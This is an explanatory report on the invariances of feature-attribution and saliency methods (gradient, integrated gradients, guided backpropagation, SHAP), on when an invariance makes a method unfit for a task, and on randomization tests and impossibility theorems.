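# Rejecting an explanation method for a task because of what it is invariant to, and the problem of saying which invariances a task requires

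## What is an invariance of an explanation method?

An explanation method takes a machine learning model, and usually one input to that model, and returns something meant to help a person understand the model. An invariance of an explanation method is a change to the model, its training data or its input that leaves the method's output the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that every explanation method has such invariances, and argued that users can safely reject a method whose invariances conflict with their task. Their experiments used image classifiers, but the idea is general, and a model with two features can illustrate most of it.

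### Models and attributions

A model is a function f that turns an input x, a list of d numbers called features, into a score. For a photograph, the features might be the brightness of each pixel, and the score might be how strongly the model favours the label "bird". A classifier has one score per label, and an explanation usually concerns one of them. The function also contains adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting them using labelled examples. An image classifier can have millions of weights, and reading them one by one doesn't explain why a particular photograph got its label.

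Many explanation methods return an attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in one output. When the features are pixels, the attribution is a picture called a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made such maps for a deep image classifier. If a model's output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near any one image, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network, so they used the sizes of those local weights as the map. A pixel in a colour image has three weights, one per colour channel, and they kept the largest in size.

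Invariances are easiest to see in the simple model from that analogy, f(x) = w·x, which is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where w is the list of weights. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-feature model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the model predicts $115,000.

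### Four attribution methods

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the score with respect to each feature:

E(x) = ∂f/∂x

Each entry of the gradient measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w, which for the investor is (1.05, 10). An extra dollar in the second investment brings in almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first.

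Gradient times input multiplies each of those derivatives by the feature's own value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂f/∂x

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The result estimates how much each feature adds to the score compared with a value of zero, and the estimate is exact for the linear model. The investor gets (105,000, 10,000). (Ancona and colleagues print the second figure as 1,000, which must be a slip, since the two have to add up to 115,000.) This reverses the ranking of the two investments, but neither attribution is wrong. The investor can use the gradient to decide where to put new money and gradient times input to see where the existing total comes from.

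Both methods use the slope of the function at a single point, which can mislead when the function flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a standard neural network component that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give the feature no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

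Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to x and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline represents the absence of the features; for images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black picture. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Integrated gradients therefore measures each feature's share of the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

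For the linear model, the gradient is w everywhere on the line from x′ to x, so integrated gradients returns (x − x′) ⊙ w. Adebayo and colleagues give (x − x′) ⊙ w/2 because their integral contains an extra factor of α. Their attributions would add up to only half of f(x) − f(x′). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients equals gradient times input on this model.

Guided backpropagation comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who wanted sharper pictures of what activates a unit inside an image network. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the score and working backwards through the network. At each ReLU it passes the signal on if the unit was active (its output a was above zero) and passes on zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a condition: the signal R that arrives from the layer above must be positive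 too. The signal that continues downwards is

1[a > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient. It shows which features drive the score through active units whose own effect on the score is positive, and it discards the rest. Take a tiny network f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − c·ReLU(x₂), with c above zero, at the input (1, 1). The gradient is (1, −c). Guided backpropagation returns (1, 0). The linear model has no ReLUs at all, and Adebayo and colleagues treat guided backpropagation as undefined for it.

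### Invariance, sensitivity and equivariance

In that small network, guided backpropagation is invariant to the size of c. It returns (1, 0) whether c is 2 or 2,000, even though the second feature lowers the score a thousand times as strongly when c is 2,000.

To put this generally, write E(f, x) for the explanation of model f at input x, and let a transformation be any defined change to the model, its training data or its input. The method is invariant to the transformation if the explanation is the same before and after, and sensitive to it if the explanation differs. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for something else, a rule about which features must receive a score other than zero.)

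The gradient of f(x) = w·x is w for every x, so an investor with a million dollars and an investor with nothing get the same explanation. The gradient also ignores any constant b added to the output, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that the gradient determines a function only up to an additive constant. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are also invariant to adding a constant. If a bank approves a loan whenever a linear score is above zero, subtracting a large enough constant from the score can turn an applicant's approval into a refusal without changing any attribution. The three methods differ in their other invariances, as the table shows for a linear model with no zero weights.

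| Change | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different input, same weights and baseline | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Constant added to the output | Same | Same | Same |
| Different weight on a feature whose value is zero | Changes | Same | Same, if the baseline is also zero there |
| Same amount added to a feature and to its baseline value | Same | Changes | Same |

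In practice, the third row means that integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a black pixel a score of zero, however large the pixel's weight.

Sometimes a user wants the explanation to change in step with the input, a property called equivariance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates it with a model that detects abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram and gives the same answer wherever the beat falls in the recording. If E(x) is the explanation for a recording x and g is a shift in time, invariance means E(gx) = E(x), and equivariance means E(gx) = gE(x). A saliency map should be equivariant here, because the important part of the signal moves with the shift. An explanation that lists the training examples that most influenced the prediction should be invariant, because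 the model treats the original and shifted recordings the same way.

Like the heartbeat detector, the linear model is unaffected by shifts if all its weights are equal, because moving every feature along by one place (with the last wrapping round to the front) doesn't change the sum. The attributions from gradient times input then shift with the features. So do those from integrated gradients, provided the shift leaves the baseline unchanged, as it does an all-black image. If the baseline varies from place to place, the input shifts but the baseline doesn't, and the method is no longer equivariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that a baseline unchanged by the shift also guarantees equivariance in deep networks for shifts like this one, and they observed that equivariance failed in methods that draw their baselines at random.

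### Models that share an explanation

An invariance to changes in the model divides models into classes whose members a user cannot distinguish by the explanation alone. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this, starting with the set F of all models that a user considers possible. Learning the prediction at an input x₀ narrows F to the models that make this prediction. Learning the explanation narrows it again, to the models that also share this explanation. The user cannot distinguish the remaining models using the prediction and explanation.

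How many candidate models remain depends on F. If the user knows that the model has the form w·x, the gradient leaves exactly one candidate. If the form is w·x + b, the gradient determines w, and the user can then work out b from the prediction. If F contains every differentiable function, a vast class of candidates remains, because functions with the same value and slope at x₀ can differ almost arbitrarily elsewhere. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it reduces the number of ways in which the remaining models could label the sample. They prove that the gradient is not informative for the set of all differentiable functions but is informative for sets of functions with suitably small slopes and curvature. How much an invariance limits what the user can learn about the model therefore depends on what they already know about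 it.

Dasgupta and colleagues instead hold the model fixed, group together the inputs that receive the same explanation, and measure how often inputs in the same group also receive the same prediction. If the explanation is the gradient, a linear classifier gives every input the same explanation, so all inputs fall into one group. Two inputs that share an explanation are then no more likely to share a prediction than two inputs drawn at random.

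### What changes, and how exactly the explanation stays the same

Some transformations of the weights do not change the function a network computes. For example, a model can compute 6x by multiplying by 6, or by multiplying by 3 and then by 2. The gradient and integrated gradients are invariant to such rewriting because both depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. Guided backpropagation lacks it. ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are the same function, but at x = 1 guided backpropagation returns 1 for the first and 2 for the second if the second uses two separate units.

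None of the four formulas includes the training data, so the data can affect these explanations only through the weights. If the linear model is fitted by least squares, duplicating every training example and refitting gives the same w, so every method is trivially invariant to the duplication. Shuffling the labels before training generally gives a different w, and whether the explanation also changes depends on the method.

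A transformation can change the input alone, as in the heartbeat example, or change both the input and the model. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a constant to every input and adjust the network to cancel it. This leaves the gradient unchanged but alters gradient times input.

The invariances so far have been exact, meaning that they follow from a formula and hold for every model or input it covers. An approximate invariance means that the explanations before and after are close, by some measure, on the cases tested. Crabbé and van der Schaar average the cosine similarity between the two attributions over many transformations, where 1 means perfect agreement. Whether an explanation counts as invariant can depend on the measure. If the sign of every weight in the linear model is reversed, the gradient goes from w to −w, which gives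 a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues does not change, because it keeps only absolute values. Display choices also add invariances. Adebayo and colleagues rescale each map to run from −1 to 1, which makes the pictures for w and 10w identical.

This distinction matters for the best-known case, guided backpropagation, which gives very similar pictures for a trained image classifier and for one with random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) records this as an empirical finding, not a theorem. The exact invariance in the tiny network above covers only the weight c. Putting a different positive weight on x₁ inside the network's ReLU changes the first entry of the explanation.

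The limiting case is an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that highlights sharp transitions in a picture without using a model or training data. As an explanation method it would be E(f, x) = D(x), which doesn't depend on f. Changing the weights or the training data leaves its output the same, so in the terms of Günther and colleagues it rules out no model. It does respond to the input, and it is equivariant, since the edges move when the picture moves (except at the borders). Adebayo and colleagues compared edge maps with saliency maps for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, and found some of the saliency maps strikingly similar to them, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges often coincide with the parts of the picture that seem relevant to the predicted label, so a viewer who already knows the label can easily mistake them for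 the model's reasons.

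## When does an invariance justify rejecting a method?

An edge detector's output does not depend on the model, so nobody can use it to find out what the model has learned. Most explanation methods are invariant to only some changes, and whether this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Adebayo and colleagues would reject a method when an invariance is "incompatible with the requirements of the task at hand". They do not define "incompatible", but we can derive a definition from a short argument.

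### The argument

The task question is the question the user wants to answer. Let M be the set of models the user considers possible, E(m) the explanation of model m at the input of interest, and Q(m) the correct answer to the task question for m. The user applies a rule r to the explanation to get an answer, and wants r(E(m)) = Q(m) for every m in M.

Suppose M contains two models m and m′ with

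E(m) = E(m′) but Q(m) ≠ Q(m′).

The rule receives the same explanation in both cases, so it returns the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the two models. This holds whether r is a glance at a picture, an expert's long study or a computer program. As Günther and colleagues note, no way of presenting or reading an explanation can restore information that it lacks.

The converse also holds. If any two models in M that share an explanation also share an answer, then a perfect rule exists: for each explanation, give the answer common to all the models that have it. A method can therefore support answers that are always correct exactly when the answer is a function of the explanation over M. An invariance is incompatible with a task when it breaks this condition, because the method then ignores a change that alters the answer. This is one kind of mismatch between a method and a task.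 (A method can also react to changes that leave the answer alone, which may mislead a reader but doesn't make a correct rule impossible.)

The argument also covers changes to the training data, if m stands for a model together with its training data. Adebayo and colleagues imagine someone who assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and trains a model on the result. Only the real data contain a relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis, so the answer to a question about that relationship changes when the diagnoses are randomized. If the explanations are the same as for a model trained on the real diagnoses, they cannot have explained anything about that relationship.

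### One explanation, three questions

Take the linear model with two features, f(x) = w·x, and a method that returns the absolute value of each entry of the gradient, as the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues do for pixels. A model with weights (3, −1) gets the explanation (3, 1). So do the models with weights (−3, 1) and (3, 1). The correct answers to three task questions are:

| Task question | Weights (3, −1) | Weights (−3, 1) | Weights (3, 1) |
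|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature has the larger effect per unit? | Feature 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 1 |
| Does raising feature 1 raise the score? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do the features push the score in opposite directions? | Yes | Yes | No |

The explanation (3, 1) shows which feature matters more, since 3 is greater than 1 whatever the signs. That is enough for someone who wants to find the most influential feature. But a person who has been refused a loan can't tell from (3, 1) whether to raise feature 1, because raising it helps under the first model and hurts under the second.

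Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the applicant raises the feature with probability p, they are right with probability p when the weights are (3, −1) and with probability 1 − p when the weights are (−3, 1). These probabilities add up to 1, so increasing one reduces the other by the same amount.

The last row depends on M. If only (3, −1) and (−3, 1) are possible, the user can safely conclude that the features push in opposite directions. If (3, 1) is also possible, the same explanation no longer supports that conclusion.

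### What else the user knows

Users rarely see only the explanation. At the input (1, 0), the model with weights (3, −1) gives a score of 3 and the model with weights (−3, 1) gives −3, so a user who sees the score as well as the absolute gradient can work out the sign of the first weight. At the input (1, 3), both models give zero, so the score doesn't help. The argument still applies when users see more than the explanation, but E(m) has to include everything they see.

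Knowing how the model was built can also remove m′ from M. If feature 1 is income, and the bank constrains its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, then (−3, 1) is impossible and the applicant can act on the absolute gradient after all.

Such exclusions need good grounds, because enlarging M slightly can undo them. The gradient and the prediction together determine a linear model completely, but Günther and colleagues also consider models that stay within a small distance ε of a linear one. For these models, the gradient doesn't help predict the outputs at other points, however small ε is. The proof takes any model in the set and any finite sample of other inputs, and changes the model only in a tiny region around the explained input. This can give the model any gradient at that input without changing its outputs on the sample. So knowing that a model is roughly linear doesn't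 make its gradient a guide to its behaviour elsewhere, unless the user also knows a limit on its curvature.

In the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, m′ is a network with random weights. The trained network in their best-known test is Inception v3, which has the right label among its top five guesses for 93.9% of the test photographs. A user who knows this figure also knows that the network's weights aren't random, so m′ is not in M. The experiment counts against a method for this user only if they also infer that, because replacing all the weights barely changes the picture, a smaller change, such as the difference between a sound network and one with a bug, probably barely changes it too. That inference is reasonable, but it goes beyond the argument above, which requires that the user could have either model, for all they know.

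### Rare exceptions and near-misses

The argument concerns rules that are right for every model in M. A user may settle for being right most of the time, and an explanation can help with that even when it leaves exceptions. Suppose half of the models that a user meets produce explanation A, and for 90% of these the answer is yes. The other half produce explanation B, and for 80% of these the answer is no. Without the explanation, the best policy is always to answer yes, which is right 55% of the time. With it, the user can answer yes to A and no to B and be right 85% of the time. Both groups contain models that share an explanation but differ in the answer, so no rule is perfect, and yet the explanation is well worth having. In general, the best accuracy available from the explanation is

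Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ P(Q = a | E = e),

where e runs over the possible explanations and a over the possible answers. This has to beat maxₐ P(Q = a), the best accuracy without the explanation, or the user has gained nothing. An edge detector never beats it on a question about the model, because for a given input it has only one possible output.

How far to rely on such averages depends on how much harm an error would do. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations that support no certain conclusion can still be useful hints for exploring data or debugging code, but they object to relying on them in legal or safety-critical settings. Adebayo and colleagues say that methods that fail their tests are useless for debugging. The two positions are compatible, because a method may be a decent source of hunches about a model without guaranteeing any conclusion about it, but only if it depends on the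 model to some extent.

When an invariance is only approximate, E(m) and E(m′) are close but not identical, so some rule could in principle distinguish them and the strict argument doesn't apply. The method's suitability then depends on whether the actual user can distinguish them, and the answer can differ between users. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random ones, starting at the output end and working backwards, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, and the pixels kept much the same order by absolute score. But when they included the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had changed. A program that reads the signed scores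 would detect the difference at once, but a person looking at the picture could easily mistake the map of a partly random network for that of a trained one.

For the person, E(m) is the picture as they perceive it, and for the program it is the list of signed scores, so the same method can be unfit for one and not for the other. Both also need a rule that turns a difference they notice into the right answer to the task question, and there may be no obvious rule when the difference is a change of sign scattered over thousands of pixels.

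### What passing a test establishes

If a method responds to a change that alters the answer, the user may still have other reasons to reject it. The gradient passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests, one on the weights and one on the training labels, but because it ignores added constants, it can't show a loan applicant how far they are from approval. To show that a method is adequate by testing its responses to such changes, one would have to check every pair of models in M with different answers, and an experiment covers only a few.

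Having no harmful invariances guarantees that a method's explanation contains the answer, but a person may still be unable to extract it. For example, a method could return the complete list of the model's weights. For a known architecture, the weights determine the function, so a perfect rule exists for answering any question about the function from the list, but nobody can apply that rule by reading millions of numbers. Another method could compute the gradient and then shuffle its pixels in a fixed secret order. It would be as sensitive to the weights as the gradient itself, but a viewer would see only noise.

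Failing a test disqualifies a method only for some tasks. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a method that ignores both the weights and the training data may still depend on the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. To show how much the architecture alone can do, they cite earlier work in which networks that start from random weights and train on only a single image learn to remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. An explanation that reflects only the architecture could therefore convey something useful about the assumptions built into it. They add that one should use such a method only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

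These are the tasks for which Q(m) is the same for all weights. One example is finding which pixels have a path to a given unit in the network. A convolutional layer connects each unit to a small patch of the layer below, so the answer follows from the wiring, and randomizing the weights doesn't change it. For this task, invariance to the weights is harmless and even convenient. But people who look at a saliency map usually want to know what the network has learned, which is encoded in the weights.

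### An impossibility theorem for popular methods

The examples so far each involve one method and one pair of models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that such pairs are unavoidable for a whole family of attribution methods once the set of possible models is moderately rich. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method with roots in game theory. SHAP switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their values in the input, and scores each feature by its average effect on the output across all possible orders of switching.

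Two properties define the family. The first is completeness, in a slightly more general form than the one for integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues let the baseline be a random draw X from some distribution, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f(X), and a single fixed baseline is a special case. The other property is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then the attribution of feature j is the one it would get from fⱼ alone. For such a model, the two properties together leave no choice about the attribution:

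Φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ(Xⱼ)

With a fixed baseline, this is the difference between the values of fⱼ at the input and at the baseline. The slope of fⱼ near the input doesn't appear in the formula.

With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, every complete method returns f(1) − f(0). The line f(x) = x therefore gets an attribution of 1. So does a function that rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, although its slope near the input is −2. A network with two ReLU units can compute this second function, as the second row of the table shows, and the functions in the other rows need at most two units each.

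| Model | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75) | 1 | −2 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | −1 |
| 5 − 9x + 10·ReLU(x − 0.5) | −4 | 1 |

Three of these models have an attribution of 1, but near the input one rises, one falls and one is flat, so the attribution doesn't determine the local behaviour. The local behaviour doesn't determine the attribution either: the first and last models are identical for every x from 0.5 upwards, but their attributions are 1 and −4. Bilodeau and colleagues prove both points in general by showing that a model can combine any behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input with any attribution, given suitable values further away.

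They state the consequence in the language of hypothesis testing. Fix a feature j and a distance δ. The null hypothesis might be that the model is constant in feature j within δ of the input, and the alternative that it varies substantially there. A test looks at the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability h between 0 and 1. Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a type I error, and failing to reject one that is false is a type II error. (The paper's wording swaps the two names, which doesn't affect the result.) The test's specificity is its probability of avoiding a type I error when the null hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of avoiding a type II error when the null hypothesis is false. A perfect test has 1 for both. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any test based on its output,

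specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where each term is the level that the user can count on whichever model they face. A test that ignores the attribution and tosses a biased coin achieves equality, so no test comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

The last step of the proof repeats the argument about the coin-tossing applicant. If one model satisfies the null hypothesis and another satisfies the alternative, but both have the same attribution, the test rejects with the same probability h for both. Its guaranteed specificity is then at most 1 − h and its guaranteed sensitivity at most h, so the two add up to at most 1. The hard part is showing that such a pair always exists, which requires the assumptions.

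Bilodeau and colleagues require that the model class M can represent piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight segments. ReLU networks can do this. The construction would fail if M contained only linear models, because a linear model can't rise from the baseline and then fall near the input. The sign of its attribution therefore reveals the sign of its slope, provided that the feature differs from its baseline value. The baseline must also leave room outside the neighbourhood for the model to switch between rising and falling. If the baseline in the one-feature example were 0.9 and the user knew that the model only rises or only falls between 0.9 and 1, a positive attribution would prove that it rises. In practice, baselines are often far from the input, as an all-black image is from most photographs.

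### Recourse, spurious features and eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. The first is recourse, where a person wants to know how to change an unwelcome decision. A loan applicant might ask how income affects the predicted probability of default. Answering requires knowing whether that probability rises or falls with income near the applicant's own figures, and the table's first two models show why a positive attribution can't settle this. The second task is finding spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier relies on. An attribution near zero doesn't establish that the model ignores a feature, though people often read it that way. The table's fourth model, for example, has an attribution of exactly zero but a slope of −1.

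This doesn't make the attributions incorrect. In the one-feature example, the attribution of 1 correctly gives how much the output changed between the baseline and the input. The mistake is using it to judge the effect of small changes around the input, which is easy to do because both can be described as the feature's "importance".

The theorem is about guarantees, so the troublesome models may still be rare, and attributions for networks trained on real data might usually point the right way. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight data sets, including a table of wine quality measurements and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They trained many neural networks to high accuracy on these data sets and computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various features of each network. They then compared the attributions with how the network behaved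 near the input. For recourse, they checked whether the output increased or decreased with the feature, and for spurious features, whether it was flat or varied.

A test of this kind needs a threshold, for instance "report that the model varies if the attribution exceeds t". Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity, and moving the threshold traces a curve. Random guessing traces a diagonal line, on which a test that catches 80% of the features that matter also flags 80% of those that don't. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients lay close to the diagonal. The attributions did not beat guessing on accuracy either. Their accuracy was sometimes above one half, but so was that of guessing, because the answers were unevenly distributed. If 90 features in 100 are flat, someone who always answers "flat" is right 90% of the time.

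These experiments average sensitivity and specificity over trained networks, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case, so the results are evidence about average performance, which the theorem doesn't address. They answer the objection that m′ is rare, at least for these two tasks and these data sets. The paper plots the results as curves without giving a summary number for each, so it is hard to tell how much better than guessing the methods could still be.

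### Ways around the theorem

One response to the theorem is to give up completeness or linearity, the axioms it rests on. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a method is complete and linear and gives zero to features the model never uses, then on a smooth model its attribution equals the gradient at the input, multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model also cause only small changes to the attribution, a bound on the remainder shrinks with the model's curvature. On a model with little curvature, all such methods therefore come close to gradient times input (when the baseline is zero), and their signs reflect the local slope. This does not hold for the models in the table because they bend sharply.

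Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and drop completeness. They start from very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, decide what the attribution should be for each, and add these up to get attributions for other models. With two features that range from 0 to 1, their first worked version gives feature 1 the model's average output when feature 1 is held at its value and feature 2 varies over its whole range.

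This doesn't help with recourse. At an input with x₁ = 0.5, the models f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = 1 − x₁ both have an average output of 0.5, whether feature 1 or feature 2 is fixed, so they get identical attributions even though their slopes are opposite. Other choices of starting attribution have a similar problem, because Taimeskhanov and Garreau require the attribution to change little whenever the model's outputs all change little. Adding a very fast ripple of tiny height to a model barely changes any output, so the attribution stays almost the same, but the ripple can reverse the slope at the input and with it the answer to the recourse question.

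Restricting the set of models works better. Günther and colleagues studied SHAP on decision trees, which make a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. If the series can be arbitrarily long, SHAP cannot rule out any pattern of predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input, and a deep enough tree can rearrange its predictions everywhere else. If the user knows a limit on the number of questions, SHAP becomes informative. Without such a limit, the negative result holds for explanations at any finite number of inputs, although Günther and colleagues leave open what a user could conclude with high probability instead of certainty.

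They also found an explanation that remains informative for very rich sets of models, and it suits recourse rather well. A counterfactual explanation is another input that gets a different label. If it is provably the nearest such input, then the model gives every closer input the original label, and the user learns about a whole region. The programs people use to find counterfactuals search by trial and error and can't guarantee that nothing closer exists, so the user learns only the label of a single point.

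Some attribution failures occur even in models without a sharp bend. *Sum-of-Parts*, a 2023 paper on networks that score groups of features, describes the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as one about complex functions with many linear pieces. It proves that attributions to single features also fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The description is a little unfair, since the troublesome models in the table have only one bend each. To see what single-feature scores can miss, suppose one model outputs 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise, while another adds half a point for each feature present. When both features are present and the baseline has neither, SHAP gives each feature one half in both models. But removing one feature lowers the output to 0 in the first model and to one half in the second. A method that can score the pair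 as a unit can distinguish the two models, and *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for grouped attributions of this sort.

A later impossibility result concerns equally accurate models that may rely on either of two nearly identical features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful to each of these models, stable across them, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The proof checker Lean has verified the core proof. The user's own requirements conflict here, because a faithful ranking must change between models that rely on different features, while a stable ranking must stay the same. The paper avoids the conflict by averaging over an ensemble of models, which changes the question from what one model relies on to what good models generally rely on.

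Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over their data and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even if the values are exactly zero. The paper constructs a model on data that lie on a ring in the plane. The model depends on feature 1, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring. This happens because SHAP combines feature values from different data points, so it evaluates the model off the ring, where there are no data, and the model's outputs there make the effects cancel.

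Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix this by computing SHAP values at those extra places too. They define the extended support as the set of all combinations of values that the features take separately, which for the ring is a filled square. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on this set if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on the feature. A model that uses the feature therefore can't share this explanation with one that doesn't, so the condition for a correct rule holds. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data table independently before computing the values. The researchers also prove that if a feature's average absolute SHAP value over the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions, and that this holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for approximating SHAP. A scientist can use this average to decide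 whether to drop a feature, but not to learn whether the feature raises or lowers the output, because taking absolute values discards the signs, as it does for the gradient.

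## How are a method's invariances found?

The formula for the gradient shows that it ignores a constant added to the output. Few people could spot an invariance in the formula for a more elaborate method applied to a deep network. Researchers have therefore either changed a model and checked whether the explanation changes too, or proved that a method's arithmetic loses information on its way through the network. The classic examples of both approaches appeared between 2018 and 2020 and concerned saliency maps for image classifiers.

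### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues took their idea from randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real experiment with a copy in which the factor under study is randomized. Their parameter randomization test compares a method's explanations of a trained network with its explanations of the same network with some or all of the weights randomized. A method meant for debugging should give clearly different explanations for the two networks.

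The test has two forms. Cascading randomization replaces the weights in the layer nearest the output with random ones and recomputes the explanations, then randomizes the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights remain. This shows how an explanation changes as the network loses more of its training. The layer-by-layer form randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which shows which layers the explanation depends on.

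The largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its cascade had 17 stages, each randomizing one more block of layers. A small convolutional network and a fully connected one were also tested, both trained on MNIST (pictures of handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes). On the MNIST test set, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of the digits correctly and the fully connected one 98.7%. The new weights were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

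"Similar" can mean several things for two pictures, so they used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels by score in each map and measures how well the two orders agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated orders.
- The same correlation on absolute scores ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the label.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small windows of the two maps.
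- The last measure summarizes the directions of the edges in each part of a map, as a histogram of gradients, and correlates the two summaries.

They used the last two only on ImageNet, since both suit natural images better than digits. To check that a high value is meaningful, they compared real ImageNet maps with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero.

The methods included the four from the beginning of this report and some related ones. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the score, then adds the maps up into a coarse heat map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heat map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the input.

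In the cascade, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave the same maps however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between: their maps kept the bird's outline but lost the signs of the values. Randomizing one layer at a time led to the same conclusions. In a separate example, the researchers replaced all the weights of an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. The guided backpropagation maps from before and after the change were virtually indistinguishable.

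These results don't divide cleanly into passes and failures. Grad-CAM counts as a pass, but on Inception v3 its SSIM with the original map stayed high, close to that of guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much a map has to change, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on how the maps look.

A programming error also partly explains why the guided backpropagation maps did not change in the published test. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) repeated the test in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps, and confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were random. With their own code, the guided backpropagation map still stayed the same when they randomized the last layer. Their result still shows that the method is insensitive to the later layers, which turn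 general visual features into a decision about the label.

The researchers had also changed their reading of the evidence. Earlier the same year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had published a short paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which concluded broadly that random networks give explanations similar to those of trained ones, "both visually and quantitatively". They had used only rank correlation, on 200 images per data set, and had found that even the plain gradient map stayed remarkably consistent through much of the cascade. In the longer paper, which also responded to criticism from Sundararajan and Taly, they added the other measures and counted the gradient as sensitive.

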